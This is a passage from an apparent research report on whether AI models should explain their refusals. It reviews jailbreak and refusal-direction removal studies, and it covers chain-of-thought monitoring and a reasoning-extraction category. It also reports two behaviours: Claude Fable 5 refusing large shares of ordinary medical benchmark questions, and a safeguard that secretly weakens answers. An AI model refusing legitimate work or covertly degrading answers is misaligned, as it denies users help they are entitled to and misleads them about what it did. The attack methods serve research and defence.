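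An attacker can collect at most the information per reply multiplied by the number of replies. In the invented example with 1,024 possibilities, three refusals with fully informative categories would give fewer than the 8.5 bits needed, while unlimited bare refusals would eventually give enough. Stopping a suspicious series of attempts early can therefore protect a system better than removing the reason from each refusal.

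Explanations might make a series of repeated attempts easier to spot. If honest users can correct a misunderstanding after one explained refusal, fewer of them will send several versions of the same request, and those who continue will stand out more. No study in this report tests this. The company would also have to connect the attempts, which is harder when an attacker spreads them over many accounts and impossible when the attacker practises on an open-weight model on their own computer.

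## Does training a model to give reasons weaken its refusals?

Explaining refusals could affect safety in two ways. An attacker who reads a reason may use it to change the request. A model trained on explained refusals may also refuse differently from one trained on bare refusals, even if nobody reads its reasons. Developers could train a model on detailed reasons and still show users only "I can't help with that." No controlled experiment has yet tested the effect of showing reasons, but researchers have tested the effect of training models to give them.

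### Training on statements, rationales or both

Kim and Kim ran the most direct test. They started with four base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests. They trained each one on 1,024 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. Only the form of the refusals differed between versions of the training data. One version had only the refusal statement, another had only the rationale, and a third had the statement followed by the rationale, as in about 89% of the refusals in the original dataset.

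A model trained only on rationales still refuses, but without stating that it is refusing. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous and could kill people.

Kim and Kim then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from four collections, which include many jailbreaks. They also measured compliance with XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless requests that look risky, such as how to kill a Python process. Each cell in the table gives the average compliance rate for the harmful requests (lower is better), then the rate for the harmless ones (higher is better).

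| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 25% / 48% | 27% / 56% | 16% / 50% | 15% / 31% |
| Rationale only | 20% / 71% | 15% / 75% | 13% / 68% | 15% / 65% |
| Statement and rationale | 21% / 39% | 16% / 49% | 14% / 44% | 16% / 37% |

Adding a rationale to the statement lowered harmful compliance by 11 percentage points on Mistral, 4 on Llama and 2 on Gemma, and raised it by 1 on Qwen. If learning to give reasons made refusals easier to defeat, we would expect harmful compliance to increase.

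It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the models safer. The explained refusals averaged 457 characters and the bare ones 89, so the models trained on explanations had much more safety text to learn from. Kim and Kim also trained models on one-sentence rationales about as short as the bare refusals, but didn't test those models on the four jailbreak collections.

More surprisingly, adding a rationale to the statement didn't reduce false refusals on most models, and on Llama it increased them. Removing the statement helped: Llama complied with 71% of the harmless requests after training on rationales alone, compared with 39% after training on both. Keeping the statement but moving it to the end of the refusal raised compliance to 60%. With the one-sentence rationales, compliance was 74%, so length doesn't explain this result.

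### Why stock phrases cause false refusals

Kim and Kim's explanation is that a stock phrase gives the model a shortcut. If hundreds of training answers begin with nearly the same apology, the model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains a word like "kill" or "shoot", without working out what the user wants. A rationale is harder to produce this way because its content depends on the request.

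One of several tests measured the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. On harmful requests, the entropy was 0.04 for the Llama model trained on both parts and 1.11 for the one trained on rationales. An entropy of 1.11 is about what three equally likely first tokens would give, while 0.04 means that the model almost always began the same way. This is partly to be expected from training on a repeated phrase, so it is weak evidence about how the model decides.

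Kim and Kim got better evidence by hiding one word of a request from the model at a time and seeing which words affected that uncertainty most. They inspected 79 harmless requests by hand. The most influential words carried the meaning of the request in 99% of cases for the model trained on rationales, but in only 9% for the model trained on both parts. For the model trained on both parts, the most influential words were the risky-looking ones in 61% of cases and words with little meaning in the remaining 30%.

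A phrase can make a model comply with fewer harmless requests even if it doesn't express a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale in the safety data, Llama's compliance with the harmless requests fell from 71% to 44%. The model seems to have learned that the phrase introduces a warning. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, it thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the model trained on rationales without the phrase explained how to use epoxy putty.

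Another experiment added the refusal statement only to training examples that contained a particular word. Adding it to the "shoot" examples reduced Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" requests from 88% to 72%, while adding it to examples with other words had almost no effect on compliance with those requests. The effect was less specific for "money". Compliance with "money" requests fell from 60% to 36% when the statement accompanied "money", but it also fell to 42% when the statement accompanied any of the other four words. With only 50 test requests per word, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

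Together, these experiments support the explanation fairly well. Training on rationales may therefore make refusals depend more on actual harm, so explaining a refusal would reveal less that an attacker could use. Kim and Kim did not test whether attackers learned less from the resulting refusals.

### The cost of specific reasons

Kim and Kim also trained models on rationales without refusal statements, using either request-specific rationales, which name the harmful action, or generic ones. Specific rationales reduced false refusals more than generic ones. Compliance on XSTest-Safe rose from 66% to 80% for Llama, from 69% to 83% for Mistral, and by 12 points for the other two models.

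They also made the models slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of direct harmful requests, compliance rose from 2% to 5% for Llama, from 3% to 8% for Mistral, from 2% to 5% for Gemma and from 5% to 6% for Qwen. On another set, it rose by only one or two points. When GPT-5.1 judged the same experiment instead of Llama-3.3-70B, no increase on either set was larger than two points. The increase seems real but small, and its size depends on the judge. Kim and Kim didn't test the specific and generic versions on the jailbreak collections, where compliance might rise more.

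The experiment has other limits. The four models in the table had 7 to 9 billion parameters and received very little safety training. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85% of the XSTest-Safe requests and only 7% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench, so ordinary commercial training had already reduced false refusals further than any of Kim and Kim's versions of that model. Rationales still helped on harmless requests in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples, but Kim and Kim ran the jailbreak tests only on the four models in the table. Those tests used fixed prompts, and no attacker read a refusal and tried again, so the results concern only what the models learned.

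### Can explained refusals be harder to remove?

People who can download a model can also edit it. One way to stop it from refusing is to find the direction in its internal activity that tracks refusal and suppress it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this works because ordinary refusals are so short and alike that the model represents them in one easily located place. They trained three small models on 5,711 ordinary requests and answers and 4,289 longer refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal statement and an ethical rationale.

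The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests before and after the edit.

| Model | Original model | Model trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% |

These are large differences, but the original models received none of the additional safety training. A fairer comparison would have trained them on the same harmful requests with short refusals. Without it, we can't tell how much of the protection came from the extra training and how much from the form of the refusals. We can't tell whether the rationale mattered either, because the overview alone made the refusals longer and gave each one a different opening. Abu Shairah and colleagues also didn't test for false refusals.

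Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked at the openings separately. If *f*ₖ is the share of refusals that begin with word *k*, one measure of their variety is

*s* = 1 / max *f*ₖ

*s* is 1 when every refusal begins with "I" and 16 when 16 different openings are equally common. Labunets argues that a repeated first word pushes the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction on every training example, which leaves one main direction for an attacker to remove. More variety should spread the refusal over several directions.

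To test this, Labunets trained a model with 1 billion parameters to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. Labunets trained each version until it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all started from a similar level. The versions with more varied openings lost fewer of their refusals when Labunets suppressed the main direction. This supports the proposed mechanism, but only in one very small model. Labunets did not test attacks that remove several directions at once, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some related evidence that wording and internal structure go together. It describes different styles of refusal that appear when researchers push a model's activity along different refusal directions.

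Varying the opening statement makes refusals harder to edit out, but it may also make them less reliable in ordinary use. Kim and Kim replaced the stock refusal statement with 15 different ones and kept the rationales. Llama made fewer false refusals and was no more willing to help with direct harmful requests. But on AdvBench, harmful compliance rose from 1% to 10% on Mistral and from 1% to 6% on Gemma. The change is probably not worth making for a model that people can use only through a company's service, because its users can't edit it anyway, but it might be for an open-weight model.

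### Learning to reason from a policy

In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method of training reasoning models to recall and apply a safety policy. Abu Shairah and colleagues credit it with making many jailbreaks less effective.

But a model can learn to write good safety reasoning without reliably acting on it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six models on examples written by seven larger reasoning models. A more capable teacher didn't always produce a safer student, and some students kept unsafe behaviour from before the training. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, the students answered safely more than half the time on many of the requests they had answered unsafely on one try.

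The unsafe answers also tended to come with internal activity that was closer to the original model's. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose among the eight answers. For each answer *r*, they compared the trained model's internal state, *h*ₜ(*r*), with the original model's, *h*ₒ(*r*), and picked the answer for which the two were least similar:

*r*\* = argmin cos(*h*ₜ(*r*), *h*ₒ(*r*))

This reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered scores on two tests of general ability by 8% and 11%. The study had no group trained on refusals without reasons, so it doesn't show whether learning to reason made the students safer or less safe than ordinary refusal training would have. It does show that fluent safety reasoning doesn't prove that the old behaviour has gone.

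Researchers have proposed several successors. When a model writes a sentence judging part of a request, *RAPO* (2026) treats that sentence as context that guides the final answer. On this view, the method fails when a request is complex and the long chain of thought contains too few of these judgements. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) criticises the usual focus on making safe answers more likely and turns to verification, or checking whether an answer complies with the rules. Adding more safety reasoning can also increase false refusals, as some remedies for self-jailbreaking did.

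For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to safe-completion training, which rewards helpful refusals. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5 was safer than o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, that its remaining failures were less severe, and that it was much more helpful. These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the two models differ in many other ways and the new reward covers partial answers as well as explanations. OpenAI's controlled experiments also favoured the new method.

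OpenAI still relies on reasoning about policies, and explains in its system card for GPT-5.6 that reasoning lets its models follow specific guidelines and policies. By September 2026, it had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, that was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to new safety training but does not say what part, if any, explanations played. Because its models have become harder to jailbreak while it has continued to train them to reason about refusals, that training seems unlikely to weaken their refusals much. Other improvements could still be hiding a small effect.

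### Learning to apply new principles

Developers can also train a model to reason about principles it has never seen. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to draft an answer, criticise it against a list of principles in the prompt, and revise it if necessary. The models first learned this format from examples written mostly by GPT-4.1. Further training rewarded drafts that were at least as good as the original model's and revisions that improved on the drafts. The principles varied between examples, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising one list.

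The training barely changed how often the models refused on the researchers' tests, but it changed how they refused. The table compares the trained models with the original models, which received the principles in their instructions, either alone or with a prompt to criticise and revise their answers.

| Method | Refusals | Without explanation or alternative | With an explanation based on a principle | With an alternative |
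|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the instructions | 3,224 | 18.1% | 80.6% | 66.4% |
| Prompted self-critique | 3,175 | 14.3% | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Trained self-critique | 3,179 | 7.5% | 91.4% | 91.1% |

The training made little difference to safety on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With no principles in the prompt, the trained and original models each complied with 7.5% of the requests. With safety principles, the trained model complied with 2.8% and the original with 2.5%. With deliberately harmful principles, the rates were 1.9% and 3.1%. The models could therefore learn to explain more of their refusals without becoming noticeably easier to misuse. But Bell and colleagues sent the requests directly, without jailbreaks, and no attacker used the new explanations to revise a request.

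*ALTSTEER* modifies the model's internal activity to make refusals more explanatory and constructive, while trying not to change which requests the model refuses. If this works reliably, developers could change how much a refusal explains without retraining the model's decisions about what to refuse.

### Example refusals as a defence

A model can also pick up a way of refusing from an example in its prompt, without training. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, put one harmful request and its refusal before each new request. They tested 220 such pairs on each of 23 models to find which pair protected each model best. They then gave other models the pair that had worked best for whichever of the 23 behaved most like them.

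This lowered the average attack success rate across 30 models by 33 percentage points when the researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and by 22 points when GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. Both reductions are large for one example.

However, the example also made models refuse harmless requests. On a set of 100 harmless requests, compliance by the models used to choose the examples fell from 73% to 41% by the phrase count, and from 68% to 47% according to GPT-4o-mini. Helm and colleagues also tested 11 of these models on attacks they had not used to choose the examples, and found that compliance with harmful requests fell by about as much as compliance with harmless ones. The example therefore seems mostly to have made models refuse more of everything, without helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

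Almost half of the 220 refusals came from Claude 3 Haiku, which Helm and colleagues favoured because it tends to explain why it is declining. They left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest attack success rate, because most of its refusals were too brief to be good examples. They did not test whether explained refusals protect better than unexplained ones.

Kim and Kim's work suggests that the wording of the examples affects how many harmless requests a model answers. They gave three of their base models a few worked examples in the prompt and varied only the refusals. With rationales alone, Llama complied with 81% of the XSTest-Safe requests, compared with 58% for bare refusals and 52% for a statement and rationale together. Harmful compliance on AdvBench was about the same in all three cases, but on MaliciousInstruct it was 6% with rationales alone and 1% with bare refusals. Removing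 the stock phrase from Helm and colleagues' examples might therefore let the model answer many of the harmless requests that their defence blocks, but it might also lead to a few more harmful answers.

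## What do explanations do for people whose requests are refused?

An explanation can make a refusal easier to accept. It can also help someone with a legitimate request get what they need, as in the balloon example. Researchers have measured acceptance much more often than practical help, usually by asking people to rate replies.

### How people rate different refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot replies each, for a total of 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. The questions were neutral, and each came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For a question about how to recover deleted messages from a phone, for example, the motive might be to help a relative or to expose another person's private conversations.

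Half of the replies were full answers. The others followed one of four strategies: a bare refusal, an explained refusal, a redirection to related information, or partial compliance. Partial compliance gives general information without usable detail and doesn't mention that anything is missing. The table shows the average ratings on 7-point scales, calculated from the published regression results.

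| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Compared with a full answer, a bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41, a 59% smaller drop. Partial compliance also cut the drop by more than half on every other measure. Explained refusals did much worse than partial compliance and about as well as redirection. Adding a reason to a refusal raised perceived transparency by 1.53 points but satisfaction by only 0.77.

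Participants rated partial compliance at least as transparent as an explained refusal, even though the researchers had designed it to hide that the chatbot was withholding something. High transparency ratings therefore don't show that users know what they are missing. People may like this hidden safeguard partly because they don't notice it.

The study also leaves out the main practical benefit of an explanation, which is that someone with a harmless request could often use the reason to rephrase it or ask a follow-up question. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, and participants couldn't do either. This may be why a reason raised satisfaction by almost the same amount whether the imagined motive was harmless (0.78 points) or malicious (0.74).

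### When refusals are frequent

Explanations may help less when people see repeated refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people 18 questions with answers. One group saw no refusals, and the other four groups saw two or four refusals, with or without explanations. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were false.

Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. When there were two refusals, explanations raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance. Explanations had no clear effect on how people rated the system as a whole. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

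The system refused these requests because it had too little information or had found conflicting information, not because of safety, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals of harmful requests. Explaining a safety refusal could help less, because admitting a lack of knowledge doesn't blame the user, while most safety rationales say that something is wrong with the request. Li and colleagues warn that too much of this can make people feel shamed or provoked. A safety explanation could also help more, because a specific reason may reveal a misunderstanding that the user can correct, whereas a user who learns that the system found conflicting information has nothing to correct.

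The effect may also have been weaker because people tire of reading the same reason, rather than of refusals in general. There were only two stock reasons, so people who saw four explained refusals read each reason twice. In Zheng and colleagues' study, an explanation still helped when half of the replies withheld something, but each participant saw only one explained refusal. Neither study separates these two possibilities.

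For people in distress, the support and suggestions that come with a refusal may matter more than the reason given for it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Participants gave example refusals an average of 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects, on a 7-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The long-term ratings were predictions, and the examples came from news reports and online discussions, where bad experiences are overrepresented. Participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a refusal happens, stay supportive while declining, and suggest help suited to the person's situation.

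### What unexplained false refusals cost

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, show how hard it can be to find the cause of a refusal from the outside. In July 2026, they tested Fable 5 on 6,845 questions from eight biomedical benchmarks. On six of them, it refused at least 8% of the questions, according to the paper's figures, although the number is given as five in the discussion.

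| Benchmark | Content | Share refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, with images | Specialist clinical cases | 8.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text only | Specialist board exams | 12.4% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 20.0% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% |

On the text benchmarks, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions. Questions like these are part of ordinary medical training and practice, so nearly all of Fable 5's refusals were probably false.

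Fable 5 answered 96.6% of the MedQA questions correctly when it gave an answer, but its score fell to 79.7% when refusals counted as errors. It missed 258 questions, of which 222 were refusals and 36 were wrong answers. The other three models all answered 215 of those 258 correctly, so at least 179 of the questions Fable 5 refused were ones that all three answered correctly.

Okonkwo and colleagues found some patterns in Fable 5's refusals but no single explanation. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the part of the exam that covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. On RareBench, refusals depended more on where a case came from, and Fable 5 refused almost every case in a collection made up mostly of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. But it answered two cases of Marfan syndrome from one collection and refused a third. The researchers found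 no pattern on PathVQA.

The paper also reports a second run, which used a more neutral prompt on the 1,115 RareBench questions that Fable 5 had refused. Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them again. The paper gives refusal rates from 48.8% to 99.7% for the different collections and attributes them to the original prompt, but the refusals implied by those rates total exactly 1,011, so the rates almost certainly come from the second run. Under the original prompt, Fable 5 refused nearly every question. The link between refusal and type of disease may still be real, but it describes which questions Fable 5 refused again after the prompt changed.

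Every RareBench refusal was a block with no text, which suggests that a safety classifier was responsible. Anthropic has described a classifier for dangerous biology and chemistry, but Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether it had caused these blocks. Knowing the category assigned to each block could have largely settled the question. Anthropic's developer documentation shows a block with a named category, but the researchers don't list categories among the data they recorded.

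Telling users the category of a refusal would not have given them answers to the medical questions, though. Most of the loss came from the false refusals themselves, and users who knew only that Fable 5 had refused could have avoided much of it by asking another model. On MedQA, sending the refused questions to one of the other models would have produced at least 179 more correct answers. A hidden safeguard would have made this harder, because users wouldn't have known which questions to send elsewhere.

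### Giving the help that is safe

In OpenAI's safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues teach the model to answer harmless requests in full and to give general guidance when only the details would be dangerous. If it can't safely help even in part, the model declines, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with safe completions and one with conventional refusals. Human reviewers compared the models' replies to 2,000 requests, probably including many that could come from either a professional or a criminal. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the other model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's definition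 of harm. In a separate automated evaluation, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were less severe.

A safe completion usually gives the user more information about the subject than a reason for refusing does, because it contains some help, but it may give less information about why the model limited its answer. A user who reads "I can't help with that because it concerns explosives" learns what the objection is but nothing about explosives. If the model gives a general answer about explosives instead, the user learns something about the subject but has to work out what the model omitted and why.

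A reply can also do both. In an example about setting off fireworks, GPT-5 listed the kinds of technical detail it would not give, then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to write a checklist of questions for suppliers. The list of withheld details is little help to an attacker if the model judges its own answer rather than the wording of the request. The larger risk is that the general guidance is harmful.

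*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. Many of the high-level answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe, because even a general account can reveal how something works or where it is weak. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that one concretely. The exact rate of unsafe answers depends on the model used to judge them, but the result is a good reason not to treat vagueness as a safety measure. Several harmless-looking answers can also add up to a harmful one, a risk that *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) tries to measure.

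Refusals can also leak information. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes tests in which models had access to a protected value and users tried to extract it. The models revealed the value in 52 of 895 attempts, and 27 of those 52 replies were refusals that quoted it. In principle, this is easy to avoid, because an explanation can name the type of information without repeating it.

A short reason probably reveals less dangerous information than a partial answer but helps an honest user less. No study in this section compares the two against an adaptive attacker. Zheng and colleagues didn't test partial help with a notice that something was left out. Their participants might have liked this less than the version that concealed the omission, but they would have known when to look elsewhere.

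### Do explanations change what people do next?

Social media offers better evidence about how people behave after an explanation, because researchers can follow what users post. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had recently removed (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, 2019). Of these users, 37% did not understand why their post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to think the removal was fair and to post again.

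*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) studied 32 million Reddit posts and linked explanations to lower odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts. This evidence supports teaching people the rules instead of only punishing them. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) reports that the removal itself may also change behaviour, so the useful comparison is between removals with and without an explanation.

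The effect of an explanation also depends on the type of violation. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million removal messages sent to Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. Longer and more elaborate messages were followed by more repeat violations, especially after harmful or illegal posts. Messages that gave causal reasons were followed by fewer repeat violations overall, and logically connected explanations worked better for formatting mistakes, where the rule is clear and the user can fix the problem. The study was observational, and moderators may write longer messages to people who already seem likely to offend again. Still, the results suggest that chatbots would do better to give a brief reason than a long, elaborate explanation.

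The comparison with chatbots works best for honest mistakes. About half of the removals in Zhou and colleagues' data were for problems with users' accounts, such as being too new to post, and only about 1% were for harmful or illegal content. Someone who learns that a post needs a different format is in much the same position as someone who learns that a chatbot misread "blow up". But the Reddit averages provide little evidence about people who want help with a crime.

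Even if later removals fall, users may have started following the rules or may have learned to disguise what they post. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research on explanations leaves this unclear. Counting a chatbot's later refusals would have the same problem. On Reddit, other users can at least see and report a disguised violation that moderators missed, whereas a chatbot conversation is usually private.

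## How much do AI companies reveal when their systems refuse?

AI companies decide how much to reveal about refusals when they write rules for how a model should decline a request, and when they choose what their software reports after a safety classifier blocks one. The rules and the software don't always match. Under Anthropic's January 2026 rules, Claude was supposed to be open about not helping, but in June the company released a model with a safeguard that secretly weakened some answers.

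### The rules on admitting a refusal and giving a reason

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in the passage on refusals that Mowshowitz quotes, requires Claude to admit when it isn't helping but lets it decide whether to give its reasons. Claude should also make clear when it does only part of a task or does it less well than it could. Anthropic uses the term deceptive sandbagging for deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that the model can do no better.

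In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted their assistant to explain every refusal. Anthropic's constitution now lets Claude judge when to explain. Claude may sometimes refuse without giving a reason, but it may not secretly give a weakened answer.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, describes the document's reorganisation around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model would fail that standard if it passed off a deliberately weakened answer as its best, but truthfulness alone doesn't require it to explain every refusal, since it can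 openly decline to give a reason. OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages explanations more strongly, because it rewards refusals that include them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in substance to the old one. But the new version has more about keeping the model's actions understandable to the people who oversee it.

OpenAI said in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it provides transparency mainly through the document itself, and promised more when it changes a model's behaviour in significant ways, for example because of local laws. It encouraged developers who build products on its models to do the same but did not require it. People can look up what a model should refuse in published rules, but can't learn from them why it refused a particular question. The person who asked about the balloon could read the whole document without learning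 that the model had misread "blow up".

### What developers learn from a block

Rules for the model don't determine what happens when a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic's software has gradually started to report more about these blocks.

In September 2025, when a developer's request triggered a classifier, Anthropic returned a code showing that the answer had ended in a refusal, but no explanation. It told developers to write their own refusal messages. The block could come partway through an answer, and the developer paid for the text produced up to that point. Developers also had to remove or change the refused part of the conversation, or the refusals would continue.

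By April 2026, Anthropic's reference page for its Ruby software library listed two more fields, one for the policy category behind the block and one for a readable explanation. Either could be empty. Anthropic had therefore built a way to report reasons before the dispute over Fable 5. In June, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* described these categories for the new model:

| Category | What the request could do | Harmless work that Anthropic warns can also trigger it |
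|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | Cybersecurity |
| `bio` | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Life sciences |
| `frontier_llm` | Help to develop competing AI models | Machine learning |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Get the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer | None mentioned |
| Empty | The block matches no named category | |

In Anthropic's example of a cyber block, the explanation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." This gives the category but almost nothing more. It doesn't identify which part of the request caused the problem, or whether the latest message or something earlier in the conversation triggered the classifier. Some blocks won't even name a category, since Anthropic describes the empty value as normal and permanent.

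Anthropic's main remedy for a mistaken block is to try another model. It warns that resending the request to Fable 5 will usually fail, but says a different Claude model can normally answer it. Anthropic explains in the revised system card for Fable 5 and in the developer documentation that what people learn about the block depends on how the switch happens.

| Route | What happens after a block | What Anthropic reports |
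|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps | The latest Opus model answers | Which model answered |
| API, by default | Nobody answers | The category and explanation, if there are any |
| API with automatic fallback | A model chosen by the developer answers | Which model refused and which one answered |
| Later requests in the same conversation, with automatic fallback | The second model may answer directly for about an hour | Which model answered |

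Other companies build Claude into their products through the API. Automatic fallback gets their users an answer but can omit the reason for the refusal. In the documented example of a successful fallback, the field for refusal details is empty. Anthropic's developer team had said that reasons would be added within days, so the gap may have been temporary. Even if the API returns a reason, people who use Claude through another company's product learn only what that company passes on.

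Anthropic doesn't charge for a request that is blocked before any output, or count it against the developer's rate limit. This is fair to developers with harmless requests, who would otherwise pay for the classifier's mistakes. It also means the company needs another way to notice a long series of suspicious attempts.

OpenAI and Google reveal different information when their systems refuse. In 2024, OpenAI added a separate field for refusals when a developer asks for an answer in a fixed format. The field contains the model's own words, which can range from a stock apology to a specific reason. As of 2025, Google's Gemini API returned a code when it blocked content, and could also rate the probability that the content was harmful, from negligible to high, in categories such as harassment and dangerous content. Developers could adjust the blocking threshold for these categories, but could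 not adjust protections such as those for child safety.

A rating shows how strongly the classifier flagged a request, which Anthropic's category does not. An honest developer can use the rating to see that a block was a close call, but an adaptive attacker could in principle use it to see whether a change had helped, even if the request was still blocked.

### Summaries in place of the chain of thought

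Companies are much less willing to show a model's full chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and kept the original hidden. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. Monitoring works only if the model isn't trained to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

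Anthropic made the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible in February 2025, but warned that attackers might use it to plan better jailbreaks. In May, with Claude 4, it started to summarise long chains of thought. Google also replaced the raw reasoning in its developer tools with summaries the same month.

Anthropic's warning fits Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that attackers needed far fewer attempts when they could see the full chain of thought. But the two researchers didn't test summaries, which could reveal anything from little more than a named category to nearly the full reasoning. A summary of o3's refusal might include the exact rule the model had recalled or only the fact that it had considered its policies.

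Anthropic uses the `reasoning_extraction` category to block requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer, since summarizing that reasoning protects little if a user can ask for the original. It directs developers to a setting that returns reasoning in a structured form. The category applies whatever the subject of the conversation, so someone who wants to see how Claude reasoned about a school maths problem could also be blocked.

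Commercial concerns probably explain part of this. In the system card, Anthropic lists attempts at distillation (training another model to imitate Claude) among the activities its new classifiers detect. A full chain of thought is valuable training material for a competitor, so the company would have a motive to hide it even if it didn't help jailbreakers.

The full chain of thought may also be getting less informative. Anthropic found that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was among the models best able to control what they wrote in their reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the newer model may be harder to monitor. This is a bigger problem for Anthropic than for users, since the company's monitors are the main readers of the full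 reasoning.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, the company said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Examples included building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips.

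Fable 5 already had classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, which openly passed requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Under the new safeguard, Fable 5 would instead answer the request itself, but give a worse answer without telling the user. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the rest of the passage, where Anthropic said it might alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or give the model a small amount of extra training.

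A careful reader of Anthropic's system card could therefore know that the safeguard existed, but Anthropic hid each use of it, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the effect on those organisations could have been large. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, the affected ones would have received weakened answers to about 30% of theirs. The real share was probably lower, because companies that develop AI tend to be heavy users.

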